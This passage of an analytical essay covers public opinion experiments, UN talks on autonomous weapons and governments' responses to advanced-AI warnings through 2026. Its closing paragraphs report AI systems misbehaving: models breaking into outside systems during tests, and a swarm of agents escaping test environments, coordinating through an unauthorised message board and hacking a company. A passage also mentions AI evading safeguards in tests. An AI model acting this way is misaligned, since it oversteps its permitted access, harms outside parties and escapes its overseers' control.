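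In this result, a moral argument about consequences outweighed a moral argument about principle. The drones' mistakes put Nigerian villagers at risk, and the Americans who changed their minds did so to spare those villagers, not out of self-interest. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) reach a similar conclusion from two national surveys. They find that moral conviction is common, but that some people's opposition depends on outcomes, especially on whether civilians are safe.

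Accuracy also affects opinion outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about mistakes changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

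The argument that autonomous weapons make too many mistakes therefore has the same weakness as the argument that mines don't work. It persuades people now but will stop persuading them if the weapons improve. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka advise campaigners to combine this argument with the claim that automated killing is wrong in itself. That seems sensible, although their own results suggest that the moral claim would not keep most people opposed to the weapons if the machines became clearly more accurate.

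Public support for developing a weapon also rises if a rival is already developing it. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39 percent supported developing weapons that use AI and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was already developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms disappear once people hear that adversaries have the technology. The Gallup figures show a less dramatic change, since nearly half the public still did not support the weapons. Someone who wants to match a rival might also prefer an agreement under which both sides stop.

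### Warnings about AI and support for military AI

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice to fully autonomous killing. People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more, although the researchers had expected the opposite, as campaigners might. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines that decide to kill had little influence on opinions about any use except fully autonomous killing, which was the least popular use in every country.

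Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see AI's risks as a reason for their country to have it. If so, warnings about dangerous AI could help those who want to build military AI faster. Baruch's warning about the atomic bomb could have had the same effect. But the nine-country survey did not assign anyone to hear a warning. People who follow the news closely might both worry more about AI and think more about defence. The warnings would then not be the cause.

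American opinion on limiting military AI also differs by party. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, published a poll taken in February, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. When the question set company restrictions against national security, 53 percent said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29 percent said they should have to give the military full access. Support for the companies' right to restrict use was 58 percent among Democrats and 43 percent among Republicans. Among Republicans who knew of the dispute, 44 percent thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39 percent called it overreach. Neither party was close to unanimous, so an argument for restraint could appeal to some people in both.

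None of these surveys randomly assigned people to hear advanced AI described as a possible catastrophe, a threat to national security, a source of present harm or a matter of moral duty, so they cannot show which description is most persuasive. The closest test is *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment that researchers at Cologne and Harvard registered for May 2026 with about 1,500 American adults. It compares delegating decisions to AI in war and in court, and varies how those decisions are governed. But it studies repugnance at delegation, and a person can find an AI judge repugnant without fearing that AI will escape human control.

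### From public opinion to governments

Public opinion is a poor predictor of which weapons a state gives up. More than two-thirds of the Americans whom Allison and colleagues surveyed strongly supported banning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The United States has joined the bans on chemical and biological weapons but rejected the ban on nuclear weapons. About 61 percent of people in a cross-national Ipsos survey for Human Rights Watch opposed autonomous weapons. Yet early in 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at a military AI summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

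One reason for the gap is that few people base their votes on such matters, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. Another is that supporters often follow their leaders. After President Biden sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, more Democrats backed the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans were against it. Republicans had not usually championed humanitarian disarmament, so they were probably reacting to the president as much as to the weapon.

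Experiments summarised by Allison and colleagues show that public opinion can still influence politicians and military officers. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that giving British members of parliament data on public opinion changed the politicians' own views on international questions. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers more wary of recommending force. Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that public preferences could affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons. A moral argument may therefore influence a minister who is not personally moved by it, because ignoring the argument becomes politically damaging once enough voters accept it. Nixon's staff treated public disgust at germ weapons this way in 1969.

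Legislators also respond to what a technology could do for an enemy. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an experiment on British members of parliament and the public about computers that could launch nuclear weapons automatically. The researchers conclude that a state might use such a system to make otherwise unbelievable threats more credible, for example to keep NATO from defending Estonia. That possibility makes automated launch more frightening but also gives governments a reason to want it.

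People accept a weapon more readily when it works better or a rival has it, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to governments. Officials study military advantage as part of their job, and the historical record also supports the finding. The weak effect of dignity is less likely to hold for diplomats, who regularly argue about legal principles and have to defend their positions to other governments. The legal criticism of drones would probably affect a parliament more than a defence ministry, because the ministry has its own lawyers to answer it.

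Experimental results are hard to apply to politics mainly because of the difference in time scale. Kreps and Wallace measured the effect of one short message on people who heard no reply. A government hears the same argument for years, along with counterarguments from its armed forces. Repetition might wear away the effect, or it might build a stigma that a single message could not.

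## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of argument at the United Nations

Governments have heard arguments against autonomous weapons since 2013. That year a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, reported on the weapons to the Human Rights Council, and campaign groups founded the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016, then handed it to a group of government experts.

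### What campaigners and their opponents said

Campaigners began with the principle of distinction and the related rule that attackers must weigh civilian harm against military gain. A sensor may recognise a rifle, but it takes judgment to see that the man carrying it is a shepherd, or is trying to surrender. Campaigners said machines lacked that judgment. They also asked who would be held responsible for a mistake, since the commander would not have chosen the victim, the programmer would have known nothing about the battle, and no court can punish a machine.

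The dignity argument holds that a machine that decides to kill a person treats that person as an object, even if the person is a soldier it may lawfully attack. Better sensors would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

Campaigners also warned that rival governments might race to build the weapons, which could then spread to small states and armed groups, and that leaders who risked no soldiers might go to war more readily. If machines on both sides reacted within seconds, they argued, a false alarm could become a battle before any officer understood what had happened. These warnings appeal mostly to self-interest, because the states that own the weapons would be in danger too.

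Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, list the advantages that supporters claim for autonomous weapons. The weapons need fewer people and may be more precise. They can also work without a radio link, which an enemy could jam. Most importantly, they remove the delay while a machine waits for a human command. This last advantage is a problem for anyone who argues against the weapons on grounds of stability, because armies would want them for the same speed that could start a war by accident.

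### Why the argument about civilians fitted badly

Rosert and Sauer are political scientists in Germany, and Sauer belongs to a scholars' group that helped start the opposition to autonomous weapons. They wanted the campaign to succeed but thought it was copying earlier campaigns too closely. To show this, they compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines.

| | Blinding lasers | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
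|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Stop killer robots |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Legal basis | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Human control, not yet a binding principle |
| Easy to recognise? | Fairly | Fairly | Often not |
| Governments in the lead | Sweden and France | Canada | No clear leader by 2020 |

Most of the difficulties arise because autonomy is a function of a weapon, not a kind of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any system, and an operator may be able to switch it on for one task and off for the next. Two drones can look identical even if only one has a human pilot. Surgeons could show governments what mines did to people, but they can't identify the victims of autonomous weapons, because a missile makes the same wound whether a person or an algorithm chose the target.

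The name "killer robots" attracted journalists, who often illustrated their stories with the Terminator. But Rosert and Sauer thought it made the weapons sound like science fiction and helped opponents dismiss the talks as premature. At least one such weapon, the Harpy, was already in service. This munition circles over an area until it finds a target, and can select and attack targets without human help.

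Their main objection was to the argument about civilians. Computers, unlike mines, may eventually be able to tell a child from a soldier. If autonomous weapons one day made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a government that had accepted the argument would have a humanitarian reason to use them. Even some opponents conceded that the weapons had lawful uses. Ships, for example, have long carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles and put few civilians at risk.

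This criticism looks right, and the later survey experiments on drones support it. But Rosert and Sauer give too little weight to one advantage of the argument about civilians. Diplomats at the CCW already accepted that weapons must not be indiscriminate, so campaigners did not first have to persuade them of a new principle.

### Dignity and a duty of human control

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners put dignity first. They expected this argument to survive technical progress and to provoke a stronger reaction from the public. They were right that better machines don't refute it. The experiments gave less support to their prediction about the public, because concern for dignity had only a modest effect.

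The argument from dignity also has a philosophical difficulty. An artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims as people either, and soldiers have fired shells at enemies they could not see for more than a century. A defender can reply that a person at least decided to fire at that place and can be asked why. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on human responsibility as much as on the victim's dignity.

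Rosert and Sauer also advised campaigners to stop asking for a ban on a class of weapons and instead ask for a rule that humans must keep control over the use of force. Such a rule would apply to a drone, a tank or a gun turret, so diplomats would not have to decide which machines count as robots. But control is also hard to define, because an officer who approves a computer's choice of target every few seconds is formally in control but may not be exercising any judgment. Rosert and Sauer themselves call the usual phrase, "meaningful human control", fuzzy.

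The phrase was politically useful because most governments already endorsed it, at least in words. President Emmanuel Macron of France had said he was "dead against" autonomous weapons, and German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013. Yet in 2020 Austria was the only EU member among the 30 states that supported a treaty. Rhetorical entrapment exploits this kind of gap between what France and Germany said and what they would sign.

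Their last proposal was for the CCW to decide by vote instead of by consensus, which its members follow by custom and the convention does not strictly require. By the campaign's count in November 2026, about three quarters of the members might have voted to start negotiations. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States and Russia could have stayed out, as they did with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

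### The case for arguing from stability and spread

Some of the campaign's allies now open with the weapons' danger rather than with human dignity. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written to persuade governments before the review conference, starts with an arms race and how fast the weapons are spreading. It then says that users probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution also mentions an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

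The case for leading with these dangers is that they concern the states that matter most. A great power may not care how a foreign soldier dies, but it has much to lose if cheap weapons let weaker enemies attack its ships and bases. Medieval monarchs had a similar reason to forbid poison. The argument also gets stronger as the machines improve, because a more capable weapon is more dangerous in an enemy's hands.

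This argument has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan, because a government's fear of a rival's weapon doesn't mean that restraint will keep the rival from having it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily prove that nobody will load new software into a remotely piloted drone after they leave. A frightened government may therefore build its own weapons faster.

The argument from self-interest is more promising for weapons that endanger their owners. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to prohibit systems that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Generals have selfish reasons to agree, because an unpredictable weapon may fire on their own troops or start a battle nobody ordered. Avoiding such weapons benefits a state whatever its enemy does, so this restraint needs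 no inspections. The same reasoning won't support Türk's other proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, if those weapons turn out to be reliable.

### Blinding lasers as a precedent

Campaigners like to cite the 1995 laser protocol. Rosert and Sauer call it a remarkable achievement and point out that the Red Cross succeeded largely by giving governments expert evidence rather than shaming them in public.

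The ban on blinding lasers is still a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not need to blind people, but armies want autonomy in many weapons because it offers speed, allows greater numbers and helps defeat jamming. The lasers were also easy to recognise and had one obvious purpose. A closer equivalent would be a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon that no major army values, but such a ban would leave out most of what worries campaigners.

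The comparison with blinding lasers no longer holds on timing either. When states banned those lasers in 1995, hardly anyone had used one to blind a soldier. The Red Cross now describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality", so a treaty would have to take away weapons that armies are using.

### How governments used the arguments

Austria made the moral case early and still makes it. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called this an "Oppenheimer moment" and said that humans, not machines, must decide who lives and who dies. The comparison with the atomic bomb added a warning about an arms race. Austria is militarily neutral and does not expect to fight a large war alone, so its government gave up little by taking this position.

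The United States used the argument about civilians to defend the technology. In 2018 its delegates gave the CCW's experts a paper on how autonomous technology could reduce civilian casualties, just as an Army lawyer had once argued that lasers were more humane than bullets. At the 2026 conference, according to Jurist, the American delegation preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. These would let the United States endorse the principle without binding itself legally.

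Russia has changed its procedural arguments but still opposes a new treaty. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer named it as the main state questioning whether the CCW should deal with the weapons. Three years later Austria and others took the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. Russia's delegate then defended the CCW, saying that the new resolution sought to undermine what states had created there, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The shift suggests that Russia cared less about the forum than about preventing a treaty. In 2026 its delegates maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. They cited an earlier paper in which Russia appealed fairly openly to military utility, saying that talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

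China's position is less clear. In April 2018 its delegates signalled support for banning only the use of the weapons. Such a ban would let every army develop and store them, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. In a paper that month, China also defined the weapons very narrowly, counting only those that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon. China could therefore support the moral principle while giving up almost nothing.

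India voted against the 2023 resolution in committee, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Indian diplomats have generally called a binding treaty premature and preferred to keep the discussion in the CCW. India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and it has not joined the mine ban either.

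Belgium moved the other way. It was not among the 30 supporters in 2020, but it later joined Austria, Brazil and 18 other countries in sponsoring the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). By March 2026 its delegation had lost patience with drafting by consensus. According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, the Belgians said the experts' "bubble" had to produce something with an effect in the real world.

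In the statements described here, none of these governments argued that it was good for machines to decide whom to kill. The United States and Russia argued about which rules were needed and who should write them. That is a concession of a kind, but an easy one to make, because saying that existing law applies does not require an army to change anything.

### The 2026 votes and the review conference

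The General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. The 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions can attract so many votes because they urge further work and don't oblige anyone to give up a weapon.

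In 2023 the CCW's members had given its experts a harder task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair kept revising a draft, and in September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that it was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

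The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the members to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. The conference was due to end on Friday, but delegates argued through the night. Russian objections defeated the attempt to get a negotiating mandate shortly before five on Saturday morning, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The United States had also opposed a mandate, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as another opponent.

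Instead, the members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the text should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told AFP the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states can regulate. The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

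Both descriptions are fair. The experts are now allowed to draft an instrument, rather than only assemble elements of one. But in 2028 Russia and the United States can still reject the text or refuse to make it legally binding, and each year of drafting gives armies more time to become dependent on the weapons.

### Why more states support a treaty

Support has grown since 2020, though probably by less than the totals have. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states that wanted a binding instrument, while the 98 that campaigners counted at the conference included some that were only open to negotiating one. Edwards reports a larger figure of 130 countries from Stop Killer Robots, which must include some outside the CCW because the convention has only 128 members. The General Assembly votes may also have raised the totals by making governments take a position on an issue they had ignored.

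The arguments alone can't explain the growth. Campaigners had been making most of them since 2013, and after seven years they had 30 supporters. The arguments may just have needed time, as Finnemore and Sikkink's account of tipping points would suggest. But the clearest change in what governments were hearing came from outside the talks.

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes that the growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine and elsewhere has "triggered" the call for a treaty. The call is much older than the present wars, so they can't literally have triggered it. Many of the drones also have human pilots, and much of the criticism of Israel's use of AI in Gaza has been about software that recommends targets to officers. Still, the fighting made it much harder for opponents of a treaty to say that autonomous weapons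 were far off. Weaker states also saw what they might face without being able to afford a defence.

Battlefield use pushed other governments in the opposite direction. The New Indian Express describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to accept limits on it, and the war in Ukraine showed that drones are useful as well as frightening. The same war led five of Russia's neighbours to withdraw from the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. How a government reacts seems to depend on whether it expects to own the new weapons or only to be attacked with them.

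Having little to lose explains a good deal about which states support a treaty. Costa Rica, Kiribati and Liechtenstein, which all sponsored the 2025 resolution, have no armies. But they had none in 2020 either, so that can't explain why support grew afterwards. Most likely, the wars made the subject urgent, and states with little to lose responded first, using arguments that campaigners had already taught their diplomats. No internal government papers are available to confirm this.

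Belgium is the most interesting of the newer supporters because it had more to lose than most. It belongs to NATO, has a substantial arms industry, and took a position that its most powerful ally opposed. It was also the first country to ban antipersonnel mines, so it may simply be more receptive than most countries to moral arguments about weapons.

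## Advanced AI: what governments have been told and how they responded

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit one military use of AI, but people who warn governments about advanced AI often want limits on the technology itself. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build. Governments expect it to bring economic growth, new medicines and military strength, so they would give up much more by limiting it than by signing a weapons treaty. Since 2023, scientists, company executives, bereaved parents and a pope have given governments five main kinds of reason for restraint.

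### Five kinds of warning

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. It called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no policy. Its appeal to self-interest is unusual because, unlike a gas shell, which threatens the enemy, an AI system that escaped human control would also threaten the country that built it.

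Dan Hendrycks, who directs the same centre, argued from national security in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. If a state builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, it may be able to disarm every other state. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop a state that is close to building it. They could spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could discourage any state from trying to dominate the others. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and to make more chips at home.

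A government may also fear losing its own power to decide, even if its ministers don't believe AI will cause human extinction. On 29 November 2026 the director and research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also said companies already use AI to develop new models. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

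Companies can also threaten a government's control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. The drawback of this appeal is that a government can respond by taking more control over its citizens and companies without limiting the technology.

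Other witnesses have described harm that has already happened. In September 2025 Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee that his sixteen-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companies to have safeguards against suicidal content in companion chatbots. Like the mine survivors, Raine gave legislators a named victim and harm they did not have to predict. But this law does little about a system that can design a weapon. Two weeks earlier, California had addressed that danger in a separate law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents.

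Moral appeals have concentrated on dignity and consent. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that people must keep proper control over the choices AI programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it". The clearest appeal to consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition could keep the ban in place even if the first were met, since people may reasonably refuse to let a few companies transform their lives, even if it could be done safely. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has often said that AI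 must not replace human agency and "must always be under human control". His wording could express either a moral principle or a concern for safety, which may be why so many governments have repeated it.

### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2025

Britain was the first major government to adopt the survival argument. In March 2023 it published a plan to encourage innovation in AI, with no new legislation at first. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the extinction statement appeared a few days later. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety, and in a speech just before it he quoted the statement's one sentence. Historians rarely find such direct evidence that a particular argument reached a head of government. But ChatGPT had astonished the public only months earlier, and the argument also suited Sunak's interests,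 because he wanted Britain to have a leading role in an important new industry.

At the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not oblige anyone to limit them.

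A year later President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States already had that policy for its own forces, but China had not publicly agreed to it before. Neither leader gave up much, because it is in a president's interest to keep such a grave decision for himself, whatever his rival does. This probably explains why the two governments could agree without inspections when they agreed on little else about AI.

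The American government then abruptly changed its language. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". His reasons were that heavy regulation could kill a promising industry, that large companies might be asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors, and that the United States intended to stay ahead.

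An election had changed the policy, as one had changed Britain's policy on mines in 1997. No new evidence had shown that AI was safer, but the competition did look closer, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. The policy changed less in substance than in language, and in its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, the administration still told officials to test the strongest models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

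Britain moved partly toward the American position. Both countries refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which the British government said did too little on national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept testing models for much the same dangers, so the new name probably made its work easier to defend to an American government that disliked the word "safety".

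Chinese officials have been more consistent. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee went further and listed the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum at Davos that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was appealing to his listeners' self-interest by suggesting that they could have more AI if they made it safe.

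The Chinese government's statements are hard to interpret because officials also use "controllable" for technology that the Communist Party can supervise. A ruling party that fears losing control of information has its own reason to want obedient machines. But a system that didn't follow its developers' instructions probably wouldn't follow the party's either, so the government could sincerely worry about losing control of AI even if it disagrees with others about who should have that control.

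### Finland's call for control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for less control than its title suggests. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. They do not propose a pause, a ban or anything like the international ownership in the Baruch Plan.

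The leaders give two reasons for acting now, both about safety and security. AI systems have evaded safeguards in tests and broken into real systems, and leading scientists and executives warn that AI may develop faster than it can be managed. In the same text, the leaders also call for human control, respect for international law and fair access to AI's benefits, but they do not mention dignity.

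None of the original signatories came from the United States or China, where companies build the strongest models. For most signatories, the limits would fall mainly on foreign companies, so taking this position requires little sacrifice. Their fear may still be sincere, since a small country can suffer from a system it had no part in building.

Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, points out how awkward it is for Finland to seek controls on AI while preparing to buy landmines. On 19 October a Finnish colonel said the army was gathering information for a purchase of a million antipersonnel mines, with about 100 million euros set aside. Nine days later Stubb and Støre met leaders from 29 countries online to discuss controlling AI. Finland had left the mine ban because Russia never joined it, and a rule on AI without the United States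 and China would have the same weakness. Estonia and Latvia, which also left the mine ban, were among the original signatories of the AI initiative.

The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. The Finns want verification, which the mine ban lacked and which a country next to Russia would want from any agreement. They once promised to give up mines whatever other states did, but they are not making the same promise about AI. Zaghloul's comparison still shows what would make Finland change its mind, because a state that left one treaty when a neighbour became dangerous could leave another.

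### The Security Council and the American reply

Two days after the Finnish appeal, France brought the subject to the UN Security Council. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it spreads dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

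The speakers appealed to both survival and security. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, but he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman appealed directly to rivals, reminding the Council that countries that compete and don't much like each other had cooperated before over a powerful new technology.

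The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right and that Britain would make AI control central to its G20 presidency in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive blocs and digital hegemony, and promoted open-source models, China's main AI export. The American and Chinese positions also suited each country's own companies.

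Yet during Xi's visit to Washington that week, the same American government made an agreement with China that set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. They could agree without settling that question, because a warning about a dangerous incident is useful even to a president who thinks AI is safe overall.

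Economic officials had prepared by discussing how to share information on risks and give early warnings, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government has accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

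### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes the G20 will adopt:

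- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham had taken advice from the AI Security Institute and had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI and a review of government cyber defences. He offered companies the institute's help and asked them to be transparent, but set no new legal limits on their models.

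His stated reasons were mostly about control. He said the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That is partly a democratic principle and partly a government's defence of its own authority. The moral and selfish reasons lead to the same policy, so readers can't tell from his speech which mattered more to him.

Three weeks earlier, other governments had made somewhat more detailed commitments. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the original signatories. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for testing models, including for loss of control, and to publishing the findings that are not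 sensitive. It presents safety as the foundation for adopting AI more widely, much as Ding did when he spoke of brakes.

Comparing what governments said with what they gave up shows how little the warnings have cost them so far.

| Date | Government | Change | Main reason given | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Recognised possible catastrophic harm | Shared danger | Nothing binding |
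| November 2024 | United States and China | Affirmed human control of nuclear use | Prudence about military AI | An option neither seemed to want |
| January 2025 | United States | Revoked the rule on sharing test results | Growth and competition | Information about its own companies' models |
| September 2026 | Finland, Norway and 18 others | Called for testing and possible international checks | Break-ins and expert warnings | Little, since few build leading models |
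| September 2026 | United States and China | Agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Some secrecy, if they use the channel |
| November 2026 | Britain | Called human control a core principle | AI that improves itself | Nothing yet |

### Did incidents matter more than arguments?

The events of 2023 show that arguments could persuade a government to act before there were many incidents to cite. When Sunak called his summit, no AI system was known to have broken into a real company on its own, but by September 2026 several had. Anthropic disclosed four incidents that summer in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI described a more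 alarming case from July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

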